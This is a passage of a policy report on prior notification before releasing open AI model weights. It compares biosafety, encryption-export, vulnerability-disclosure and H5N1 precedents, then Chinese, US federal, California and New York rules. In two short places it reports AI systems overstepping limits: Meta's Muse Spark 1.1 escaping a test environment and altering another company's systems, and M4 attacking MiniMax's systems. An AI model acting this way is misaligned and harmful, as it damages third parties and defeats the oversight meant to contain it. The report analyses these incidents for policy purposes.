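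Kenya then has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receipt to decide. It may approve the import with or without conditions, prohibit it, extend the deadline, or ask for more information, in which case the clock stops while it waits. Silence does not count as consent, although Kenya can say in its acknowledgement that the shipment may proceed after at least 90 days without written consent. Kenya may refuse even if the science is uncertain, and it can require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it. This procedure is called advance informed agreement.

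A lighter rule covers maize that people will eat, feed to animals or process, because nobody intends to plant it. A state that approves such a crop for domestic use must post the decision on a public website, the Biosafety Clearing-House, within 15 days. It doesn't have to write to each country or wait for replies. Other states can decide under their own laws whether to accept the crop.

States have used the website far more than the consent procedure. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) draws on reports from more than 90 countries. Only 19 had received a notification about organisms for release into the environment during the reporting period, and 15 had made a decision on one. Nine reported an approval, seven of these with conditions, and two reported a prohibition. By January 2020 the website held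 2,428 decisions of both kinds, up from 876 eight years earlier. Governments outside the treaty had contributed 294 of them, though they have no duty to post anything.

The low number of notifications may mean that few countries import modified seed for planting, or that some exporters don't notify. By 2020 no country had brought a valid complaint against another, but that doesn't rule out missed notifications, because countries that never check shipments wouldn't detect them.

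Some governments have not said where to send a notice. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) lists 13 parties that had not provided details of an authority to handle notifications, more than twenty years after the protocol took effect.

The consent procedure would work badly for weights. If Kenya refuses the seed, the company can still sell it to Vietnam. A lab cannot keep published weights out of one country, so Kenya's refusal of a model would either stop the release worldwide or have almost no effect.

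### Encryption source code

The United States controls exports of encryption software because people abroad could use it to keep secrets from American intelligence and law enforcement. Posting source code on a public website makes it available in every country at once, so officials faced much the same problem that open model weights now pose. At the time, courts were also considering whether code counts as speech.

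In the early 2000s, anyone who published encryption source code online had to email the code or its web address to two US government addresses by the time it went online. One belonged to the export control office, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the other to an official who coordinates encryption requests. Publishers did not need approval or have to screen downloads. People who later used the code did not have to send another notice.

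Since March 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* has required the email only for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. Most software uses standard methods, so most publishers no longer have to send one. The second address for the email is at the National Security Agency, according to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, a guide for open-source projects.

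This rule gave the agencies a list of web addresses but no time to act on them. The decision to stop requiring most of the emails suggests that the agencies had learned little from them.

The email rule for published encryption code was easy to follow, and publishers had a good reason to follow it. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, code that requires an email is free of export control once the publisher sends it. Code that remains under control needs a licence for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applies. A lab that may already publish weights freely would gain nothing by sending a similar email, so an email rule for weights would need a stricter rule for labs that don't send one, as China's proposed automatic licence would have.

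The bureau controls encryption software because the software can encrypt, not because of any information the code conveys to a reader. The same reasoning fits model weights well, since hardly anyone downloads weights to read them.

The 2021 exemption is harder to copy. A programmer can usually tell from the code whether an encryption method is standard, but a lab can't tell whether a model is unusually good at hacking without testing it. An exemption for ordinary models would have to rely on an assessment or a rough substitute such as the model's size. The rule on updates would also be a problem, because a publisher who has posted non-standard code online must give notice again if the address changes, but not if the code does. Under that rule, a lab could replace a weak model with a much stronger one on the same page without notifying anyone.

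### Software flaws

When security researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately and wait before publishing the details. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is mostly custom rather than law. The maker usually gets 90 days to prepare a fix. It can ask for more time, but it can't forbid publication, and the deadline gives it a reason to hurry.

The wait is useful only if the maker can repair the weakness in time, and the backlog from Project Glasswing shows that volunteer maintainers often can't. A weakness in a widely used mathematical method is even harder to fix, because no single maker can repair it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government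 before the public and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates.

Everyone who uses the affected cryptography will have to replace it with newer standards based on different mathematics. The two companies had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Even organisations that know what is wrong may therefore need more than the usual 90 days. They also cannot count on secrecy lasting, because other laboratories could make the same discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge.

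Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so nobody needed time for repairs. Anthropic seems to have decided whether to keep findings secret based on whether people relied on what it had broken, which is a sensible test for weights too. Releasing a model that can break into an obsolete program requires less notice than releasing one that can break into software hospitals still run.

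The December announcement also showed that a warning without details can cause trouble. The US government had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the companies explained them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. An office that receives a confidential filing about a dangerous model should decide in advance what it will say if the news gets out.

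The companies' statement mentions reports to only one government. People in every country use the internet's cryptography, but the companies had no international office to which they could report a weakness in it. A lab that found a dangerous capability in its own model before releasing the weights would have the same problem.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

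Before publication, both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the journals' editors asked for the review, while *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* says government officials did. There was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research at that stage because of possible misuse, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

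In December 2011 the board recommended unanimously that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and that authorised researchers receive the full versions. The board had no legal power over publication, but both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported. Influenza researchers also agreed to temporarily halt this kind of work.

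The compromise lasted less than four months. At a February 2012 meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers with more information about how easily the viruses spread. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

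*One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the reversal. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, and it could not make the redaction work. Ken Berns, a board member, said there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to create one. A staged release of weights to vetted researchers would face the same problem, and each researcher would also have a file they could copy.

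The board's advice had influence largely because only two journals had to wait, both were willing, and the scientists depended on journals for recognition and on the US government for funding. A company that wants to publish weights doesn't need an editor's approval. Hugging Face is the nearest equivalent to a journal, but if it declined to host the file, the company could use another server.

The review also came very late. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so other scientists already knew that such a virus was possible. A hosted launch gives rivals similar knowledge about a model before its weights are public. In 2007, the board had proposed a framework for overseeing this kind of research, but according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, it was still waiting for an official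 response when the controversy began. The government issued a policy for overseeing the research itself on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers.

H5N1 was an exceptional case, so it is weak evidence of how often voluntary review would succeed. But it shows that a body with no power to block a publication can still delay it for months if the people who control the publication want advice.

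### The four compared

| | Cartagena Protocol | Encryption source code | Software flaws | H5N1 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First shipment of an organism for release; for food and feed crops, approval at home | Putting code online; since 2021, only non-standard methods | Discovery of a flaw | Submission of two papers open to misuse |
| Sender | Exporting state or exporter; for food and feed, the approving state | The publisher | The finder | The journals or US officials |
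| Recipient | The importing state; for food and feed, a public website | The Bureau of Industry and Security and the National Security Agency | The software's maker; in December 2026, the US government | An expert board advising the US government |
| Waiting period | 270 days, which the importing state can extend; none for the website | None | Customarily 90 days | None fixed; over four months from the first advice to *Nature*'s publication |
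| Power to refuse | Yes, for the importing state | None | None for the maker; the finder decides when to publish | None for the board; the journals could decline |
| Record | 19 countries reported notices and 2 a prohibition; 2,428 decisions online | Government dropped most of the emails in 2021 | Many companies patch quickly; volunteers fall behind | Both journals waited, then published |

### What fits a release of weights

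The strongest arrangements in the table depend on someone who can act on the notice. An importing state can stop a shipment of seed at the border, and a software maker can repair its program. But people in every country can download published weights without passing a checkpoint, and no vendor can remove the danger by issuing a patch. Only the developer can change the model before release, and the developer is the party giving notice.

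Encryption code is the closest match to model weights in form, since it also spreads worldwide once released and nobody can recall it. It is also the case in which the government asked for least. Opponents of stronger rules for weights could fairly cite the American officials who stopped requiring permission for files that anyone could copy, and then dropped most of the notices too. But standard encryption was already available around the world, so holding back one more copy would have achieved little. That reasoning applies to most open-weight models, though not to the first one that can do something new and dangerous.

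The Protocol's website would be easier to adapt than its consent procedure. A single entry reaches every government, so no one has to decide which states to notify. But the timing would have to change. After a country approves a crop, farmers still have to grow it and traders have to ship it, so other states may have months to react to an entry posted 15 days after the decision. A lab can upload weights minutes after deciding to release them. For a release on 1 March, the lab would have to post the entry in January or February and then wait.

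The Protocol also offers a workable guide to what such an entry could safely contain. Exporters may ask the importing state to keep some information confidential, but not their name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment or the plans for an emergency. A lab could publish the equivalent information about a model and give the details of its hacking tests only to officials.

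Vulnerability disclosure can help with the flaws a model finds, but not with its general ability to find them. Each flaw is in a particular program, which usually has a maintainer. During a hosted phase, a lab could run its model on widely used software and send the results to the maintainers before it uploads the weights. This would add to the backlog of volunteer maintainers and wouldn't address flaws in programs the lab didn't examine.

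The Protocol also covers accidents. If a state learns of an unintended release that may cross a border and is likely to do significant harm, it must notify the affected states as soon as it knows and consult them immediately. For AI, the equivalent would be the theft of a closed model's weights, or the discovery that a model already released is much more dangerous than its tests suggested. In both cases it is too late for prior notification, but a warning could still help hospitals and software makers prepare. Governments would need to know whom to call, and 25 parties to the Protocol, including Brazil, have yet to provide a contact point for such warnings.

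## How does China's registration of open-weight releases work?

Since 16 October 2026, Chinese labs have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they send certain AI technologies abroad. Publishing the weights of a very large model appears to count. The registration form mainly covers who is exporting what, to whom, for what purpose and at what price, none of which concerns what an attacker could do with the model.

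### A rule in force and a draft

The requirement comes from Announcement No. 48, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), contains a rule that took effect the day it was issued and a proposal for later. News reports often fail to distinguish the two.

Anyone exporting a technology on the attached list must first register the export on the ministry's online trade platform. The duty applies when an owner transfers the technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry names. It also covers exports already under way. The announcement doesn't mention uploading weights, but a public licence such as MIT lets people in every country use the file, so an upload presumably counts as licensing for use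 abroad.

The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, which the ministries have revised several times since 2001. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The catalogue classes technologies as either prohibited or restricted. According to the translators' introduction to MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, while other laws govern how officials review exports of restricted ones. The proposal would prohibit 14 of the new technologies and restrict the other 26, which would then need an export licence.

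The public could comment on the proposed controls until 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described them as proposed on 2 November, and no final catalogue seems to have followed by early December. For now, a lab has to register but does not need the new licence. The announcement requires only registration, even for a technology on the proposed list of prohibitions.

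### Which models the draft covers

The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on the less sensitive "important data", whatever their size.

For other large models, the draft classes the core technology as restricted if the developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model, the model has at least 2 trillion weights, or its capability ranks in the global top ten (Rong, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*).

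The first two tests cover different models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight in use, and many of the largest models use only a small share of their weights for any one token. A model with 2.5 trillion weights that uses 60 billion of them at a time and learns from 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion operations to train, or about 1.4 × 10^25. That is a seventh of the operations threshold, so the draft would not cover this model if it counted only operations, but the model is well over the limit on weights.

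The ranking test is the hardest to apply because a model's rank depends on whose test is used. In Amazon's tables, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 on a public coding test but scored far below it on Amazon's own tasks. A lab whose model ranks near tenth could argue that it is in the top ten or that it isn't. The model could also drop out of the top ten a month later if competitors released better ones.

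Rong lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models with more than 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but according to Rong it ranks in the top ten. The thresholds therefore cover China's leading models and exempt the great majority of open-weight releases, which mostly solves the problem of an office receiving more filings than its staff can read.

The draft would also prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. A strong general model can do both. It is unclear from the ministry's published answers whether releasing such a model would count as exporting either technology. If officials treated a model as malicious-code technology, its developer could not export it at all.

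### What counts as an export

In MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of questions and answers published with the announcement, a spokesperson explains that an export happens when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Someone in Brazil who uses a Chinese model through an app never receives the weights, so no export of the model has taken place. For a restricted model, the draft would work like this:

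| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| A lightweight version running on a user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| New publication as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
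| Other installations on servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Weights or papers already public | Outside the rules |

The last row means that nobody has to register Kimi K3 again, since its weights have been public since July. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that the draft does not affect past open releases and that future ones get the automatic licence.

### From finished model to upload

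Suppose a lab in Hangzhou has finished a model with 2.5 trillion weights and wants to publish them on 1 March, while the interim rule still applies. The lab can offer a hosted version in February without registering, because hosted access is not an export.

Before uploading a model, the lab checks it against the attached list and, if it exceeds the limit on weights, registers it on the ministry's platform. The form asks for a recipient, a destination, a use and an expected value. These questions suit a sale between two companies, but the lab is giving the file at no charge to anyone in any country, for any purpose the licence allows. The announcement sets no waiting period and describes no procedure for refusing a registration, so on the text alone, the lab could register and upload the weights on the same day.

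If the draft had taken effect by then, the lab would need a licence for the upload. The spokesperson promised automatic licensing and similar conveniences for open-source AI, which would "basically" let exporters file and export at once (即报即出). Little would change for the lab that day, but the upload would depend on a licence that officials could, in principle, stop granting automatically.

Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to run a lab's unpublished restricted model on its own servers. This counts as an installation abroad, so the lab needs an ordinary licence. If officials take months to process it, the lab could instead publish the weights under an automatic licence and let the bank download them. The draft would then impose stricter requirements on a lab that sends its model to one identified customer than on a lab that gives it to everyone.

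### DeepSeek, MiniMax and GLM-5.3

Late on 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had gone through the registration formalities and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this more strongly, as state approval. "Approval" suggests that officials examined something and could have turned it down, and nothing in the announcement provides for that.

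The post doesn't identify what the companies registered. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) links to another Yicai report that on 20 October DeepSeek had published its internal software for running models, so DeepSeek's filing may have concerned that software rather than new weights. Neither company immediately answered requests for comment (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The episode is decent evidence that the system can process a filing within days, but it reveals very little about how officials would treat a dangerous model.

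GLM-5.3 came too early to show how registration works, because people had been downloading its weights for more than a month before registration began. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) pairs the model with the announcement in its headline. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights two weeks later, according to the US standards agency NIST, while one index of open models dates the release to 4 September.

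GLM-5.3 was good at the kind of work the draft would control. Anthropic ran it 410 times on ExploitBench, and it completed an attack in 50 of them. Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model behind Project Glasswing, completed 56. The American testing centre CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first in hacking among the open-weight models it had evaluated, though its combined results put the model about four months behind the US frontier. Z.ai said that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected late in training. If the registration had existed in August and GLM-5.3 had met one of its tests, Z.ai would have had to file, but the main items on the form would not have revealed any of these results.

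### Reasons given and reasons suspected

The ministry's spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for controlling AI, saying that attackers could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and that "non-state actors or malicious entities" who obtained it could endanger China and humanity. The second reason was to encourage open source and international co-operation. The spokesperson also said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country.

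These reasons conflict when it comes to weights. Publishing a model gives it to every non-state actor with enough hardware, yet the draft makes publication the easiest route. Yuyuan Tantian defends openness on the grounds that training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights allow many more researchers and governments to find dangers and build protections. This is true, and one of the better arguments for openness, but most of those researchers would start testing only after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

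Some Chinese commentators read the draft as a safety measure. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the researcher Zhao Qiuyan calls the AI entries a new way to prevent proliferation. The two hacking entries support that reading. The automatic licence counts against it, as does the form, which doesn't ask for the test results a safety office would want.

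Industrial policy explains more of the announcement. The trade scholar Cui Fan told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies. Solar cells and gene therapies appear on the same list as AI, and the registration duty fits sales of technology and companies much better than it fits uploads. Rong traces this to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Manus then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus called off the deal in August. A duty to register foreign takeovers would have given the authorities much earlier warning.

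On a third reading, the government wants the option to restrict open releases later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. The history of the draft fits this reading well. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, officials had been discussing restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) since June, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry had warned regulators about tighter controls. So far, officials have chosen the lightest option for open releases. But once a licence exists, they could tighten it by removing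 the automatic treatment, which is simpler than creating a new control in a crisis.

The leverage would apply only to future models, so a foreign company that depends on Qwen would lose only later improvements. The second and third readings are compatible and together explain nearly everything in the announcement. The safety reading explains two entries on the list but not the treatment of open releases.

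### What could make Beijing tighten the rules

In August, Webster considered what might lead China's government to restrict open weights, starting with what it gains from them. Open releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, create goodwill and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They attract investors and staff to start-ups that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. They also put pressure on American companies' prices, which would please Chinese leaders who resent American chip controls.

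Webster doubts the common suggestion that the government will act once dissidents can use open models against the Communist Party. Even with a powerful model, a dissident would struggle to reach many people without being traced, because people in China have to pass identity checks to get online and to post on the large platforms, which the authorities watch closely. Developers also train some political restrictions into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

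He thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change the government's mind, though they evidently had not by August. The evidence has changed since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Claude Mythos 5, and M4 has attacked MiniMax's own systems. Chinese hospitals and banks run flawed software, as everyone does, and a criminal abroad can use a Chinese model to attack them. The two hacking entries in the draft suggest that officials have noticed.

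Webster also warns against treating Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source and openness" as settled policy. Xi asked for security and controllability in the same speech, and Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these goals with openness. The draft is consistent with that conclusion, because it makes open release easy while creating the means to restrict it.

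The planned release of M4's weights will be a better test than the October filings because the model exceeds the draft's size limit. If officials allow the release without changes, despite what the company has reported about the model, it will be hard to argue that registration is a safety measure.

### Does a filing that always succeeds change anything?

Yuyuan Tantian says that registration is meant to learn about demand for exports in advance, and that companies can carry on with business as usual. On this account, the filing is meant to help the ministry plan.

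Registration may still have a small effect. A lab has to assign someone to check each release against the list, and the ministry gets a named contact to call. The possibility of a future refusal can also affect what labs do, even if a refusal is unlikely. If a blocked release would cost a lab 100 million yuan and the lab puts the chance of a block at 2%, its expected loss is 2 million yuan. It would spend up to that much to remove the risk, for instance by sounding out officials months earlier and dropping a feature they dislike. Outsiders would not see these changes and would conclude that every filing succeeds.

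There is no public evidence yet that any lab has delayed or altered a release because of the registration. MiniMax is holding back M4's weights and DeepSeek has adopted a release policy, but both companies present these as their own decisions. The registration might even encourage open releases if labs find the ordinary licence for private installations slow.

### What other countries learn

Companies register with one ministry in Beijing. The announcement does not create a public register or require notice to foreign governments. The first two filings became public through a social media post, after the companies had finished their releases.

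PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States had made progress on a separate mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. That would help after a theft or an attack, but the planned release of a capable model is not an incident, and only the two countries would take part. Under the draft, members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, would get easier access to Chinese technology, but the ministry has not offered them advance notice of releases or test results.

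In a dispute over the duty of prevention, a registration would show that the Chinese government knew a release was coming, but not that it knew the model was dangerous.

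## What do the United States and the European Union ask before weights are published?

An American company can publish the weights of a frontier model without telling the federal government first. Since August 2026 the White House has asked developers to submit their most capable models for testing, but the request is voluntary and covers only closed models. California requires a public report by the day of release, though only for models trained with a very large amount of computing. The European Commission gets the earliest notice, sometimes months before a model is finished, because the EU rule depends on the computing used in training rather than on release.

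### From monitoring to voluntary tests

In July 2024 NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, advised the Biden administration to monitor open weights instead of restricting them. It found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that officials collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each risk, and consider acting when a model crossed one. Those actions could include requiring a licence before release or banning the publication of certain weights, but NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk first.

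The agency was more willing to recommend prior assessment. It wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, and to publish the results as far as possible. It also advised officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a new capability appearing in the leading closed models and appearing in open ones. Restrictions on weights work best during that time. The British estimate of this runway for hacking is four to seven months, which is a short time for a government to write a rule from scratch.

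Federal testing then grew through agreements with individual companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The White House was also drafting a general arrangement. An early version, which it scrapped, would have invited companies to give the government access to a model for 90 days before its public launch. According to The Washington Times (2026), companies worried that this would delay products or keep them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. The newspaper adds that reports linked the opposition to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and that OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

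President Trump signed a shorter version on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified set of hacking tests. It also gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

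The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to those partners, which may be well before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer five. Because the tests measure only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The order also forbids officials to treat it as authority to require a licence or preclearance for publishing a model. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials added that distinction when they wrote the framework.

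The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work together to find software flaws and distribute patches. A warning about a strong open-weight model would be more useful to its members than to most recipients, because they run the systems at risk, but the order does not provide for anyone to send them one.

### The exemption for open models

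Officials finished the framework on 1 August and went through it with staff of the large technology companies three days later. They did not publish it, so the public knows its contents only from people who attended or were briefed.

By their account, a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a separate clause bars reading the framework as a restriction on open models after their release. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit staff access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release.

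*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the exemption applies to open models made by US companies. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that it would mainly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Executives also said that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety problems came to light later, so those three companies have reason to take part even though the review is voluntary.

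Chinese open models are outside the framework because it relies on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. A lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Removing the exemption would therefore not have brought in the strongest open-weight models.

Without the exemption, the review might not have covered many American models either. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, so it would probably not have counted as state of the art. For now, the exemption excuses few models that would otherwise have faced review. It will matter more if an American company builds an open-weight model that matches the best closed ones, and by then companies will have made plans that depend on the exemption.

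### Who asked for it

That summer, Nvidia and a newly formed group called the Little Tech Association led a campaign in defence of open models. Nvidia sells chips to people and companies that run open models, and it also publishes models itself. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to the campaign.

The timing supports him. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of others published their letter in support of open weights. Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, they joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* also lists Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as signatories. The following week, Nvidia's chief executive,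 Jensen Huang, met the commerce secretary and the president. Nvidia staff then took part in the meetings on the framework, where open models came up, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

None of this proves that the campaign caused the exemption. The companies were mainly fighting the threat of export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models after the accusations of distillation. A company could sign a letter against a ban and still accept a month of testing. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the meetings. Many of those who benefit from the exemption therefore had no chance to discuss its terms.

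### MacCarthy's case against it

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea. But he objects to how an argument against banning them turned into one against testing them.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because the testing company had misconfigured it, and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after putting the model on sale. It was also planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt 1.2 from tests that 1.1 should undergo, since both could get out of control in the same way and publishing the weights is a separate business choice.

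He then answers the objection that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. He says people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is his weakest point, because the provider of a closed model can close the account of anyone who does this. A better answer is that testers can remove the safeguards before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

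MacCarthy would ban models that fail review, because he accepts that a review needs consequences. He concedes that American law cannot easily reach foreign hosts. But it can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and he thinks enforcing the ban against them would drive a banned model underground and deter ordinary businesses from using it. Determined attackers with their own machines could still run it. He relies on cooperation with China to deal with them, and argues that the United States would negotiate from a stronger position if every model, foreign or domestic, had to pass American tests to enter the American market.

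Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues against this view, saying that closed and open models have different lifecycles and security properties, so identical treatment would produce paperwork without equal protection. The models do differ, but the difference supports MacCarthy's position. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so a test before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability.

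### Signs of a change

The exemption looked temporary almost immediately. At the meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported, citing *WIRED*, that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

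No announcement of that change seems to have followed by early December. It could have happened without outsiders knowing, because the framework itself was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That week more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text. Secrecy is a particular problem for a rule with a capability threshold, because a start-up planning an open release can't tell whether its model would qualify if it has seen neither the framework nor the classified tests.

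### California and New York

Unlike the federal government, California requires disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning.

Such a developer must publish a report on its website before or when it deploys a new model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and publish and follow a general framework for managing those risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if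 lives are in immediate danger.

The law applies to published weights, although it doesn't mention them. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else for use, modification or copying, among other things, and uploading weights to Hugging Face makes them available for all three. The law has no exemption for open models.

It is also stricter than most company policies on one part of the marginal-risk problem. A developer may disregard the risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source is not another foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). So a lab can't dismiss its model's instructions for a weapon on the ground that a rival's open-weight model already gives them.

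However, SB 53 is a weak form of prior notification. A developer can publish the report at the same time as the weights, and no official has to read it first. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot delay a release. The computing threshold is also high enough that the imaginary Hangzhou model, with 2.5 trillion weights, would fall well below it.

New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill, passed in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have forced some to hold back weights. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated dropped the prohibition and followed California's law closely. The main difference for large developers is that they must report safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours. The Act's definition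 of deployment again includes making a model available for copying and modification, so it covers publishing weights.

Both laws face pressure from Washington. A presidential order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a single national standard, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but an act of Congress could override it. If Congress overrode both laws without creating a federal reporting duty, American developers would not have to report to anyone when they published weights.

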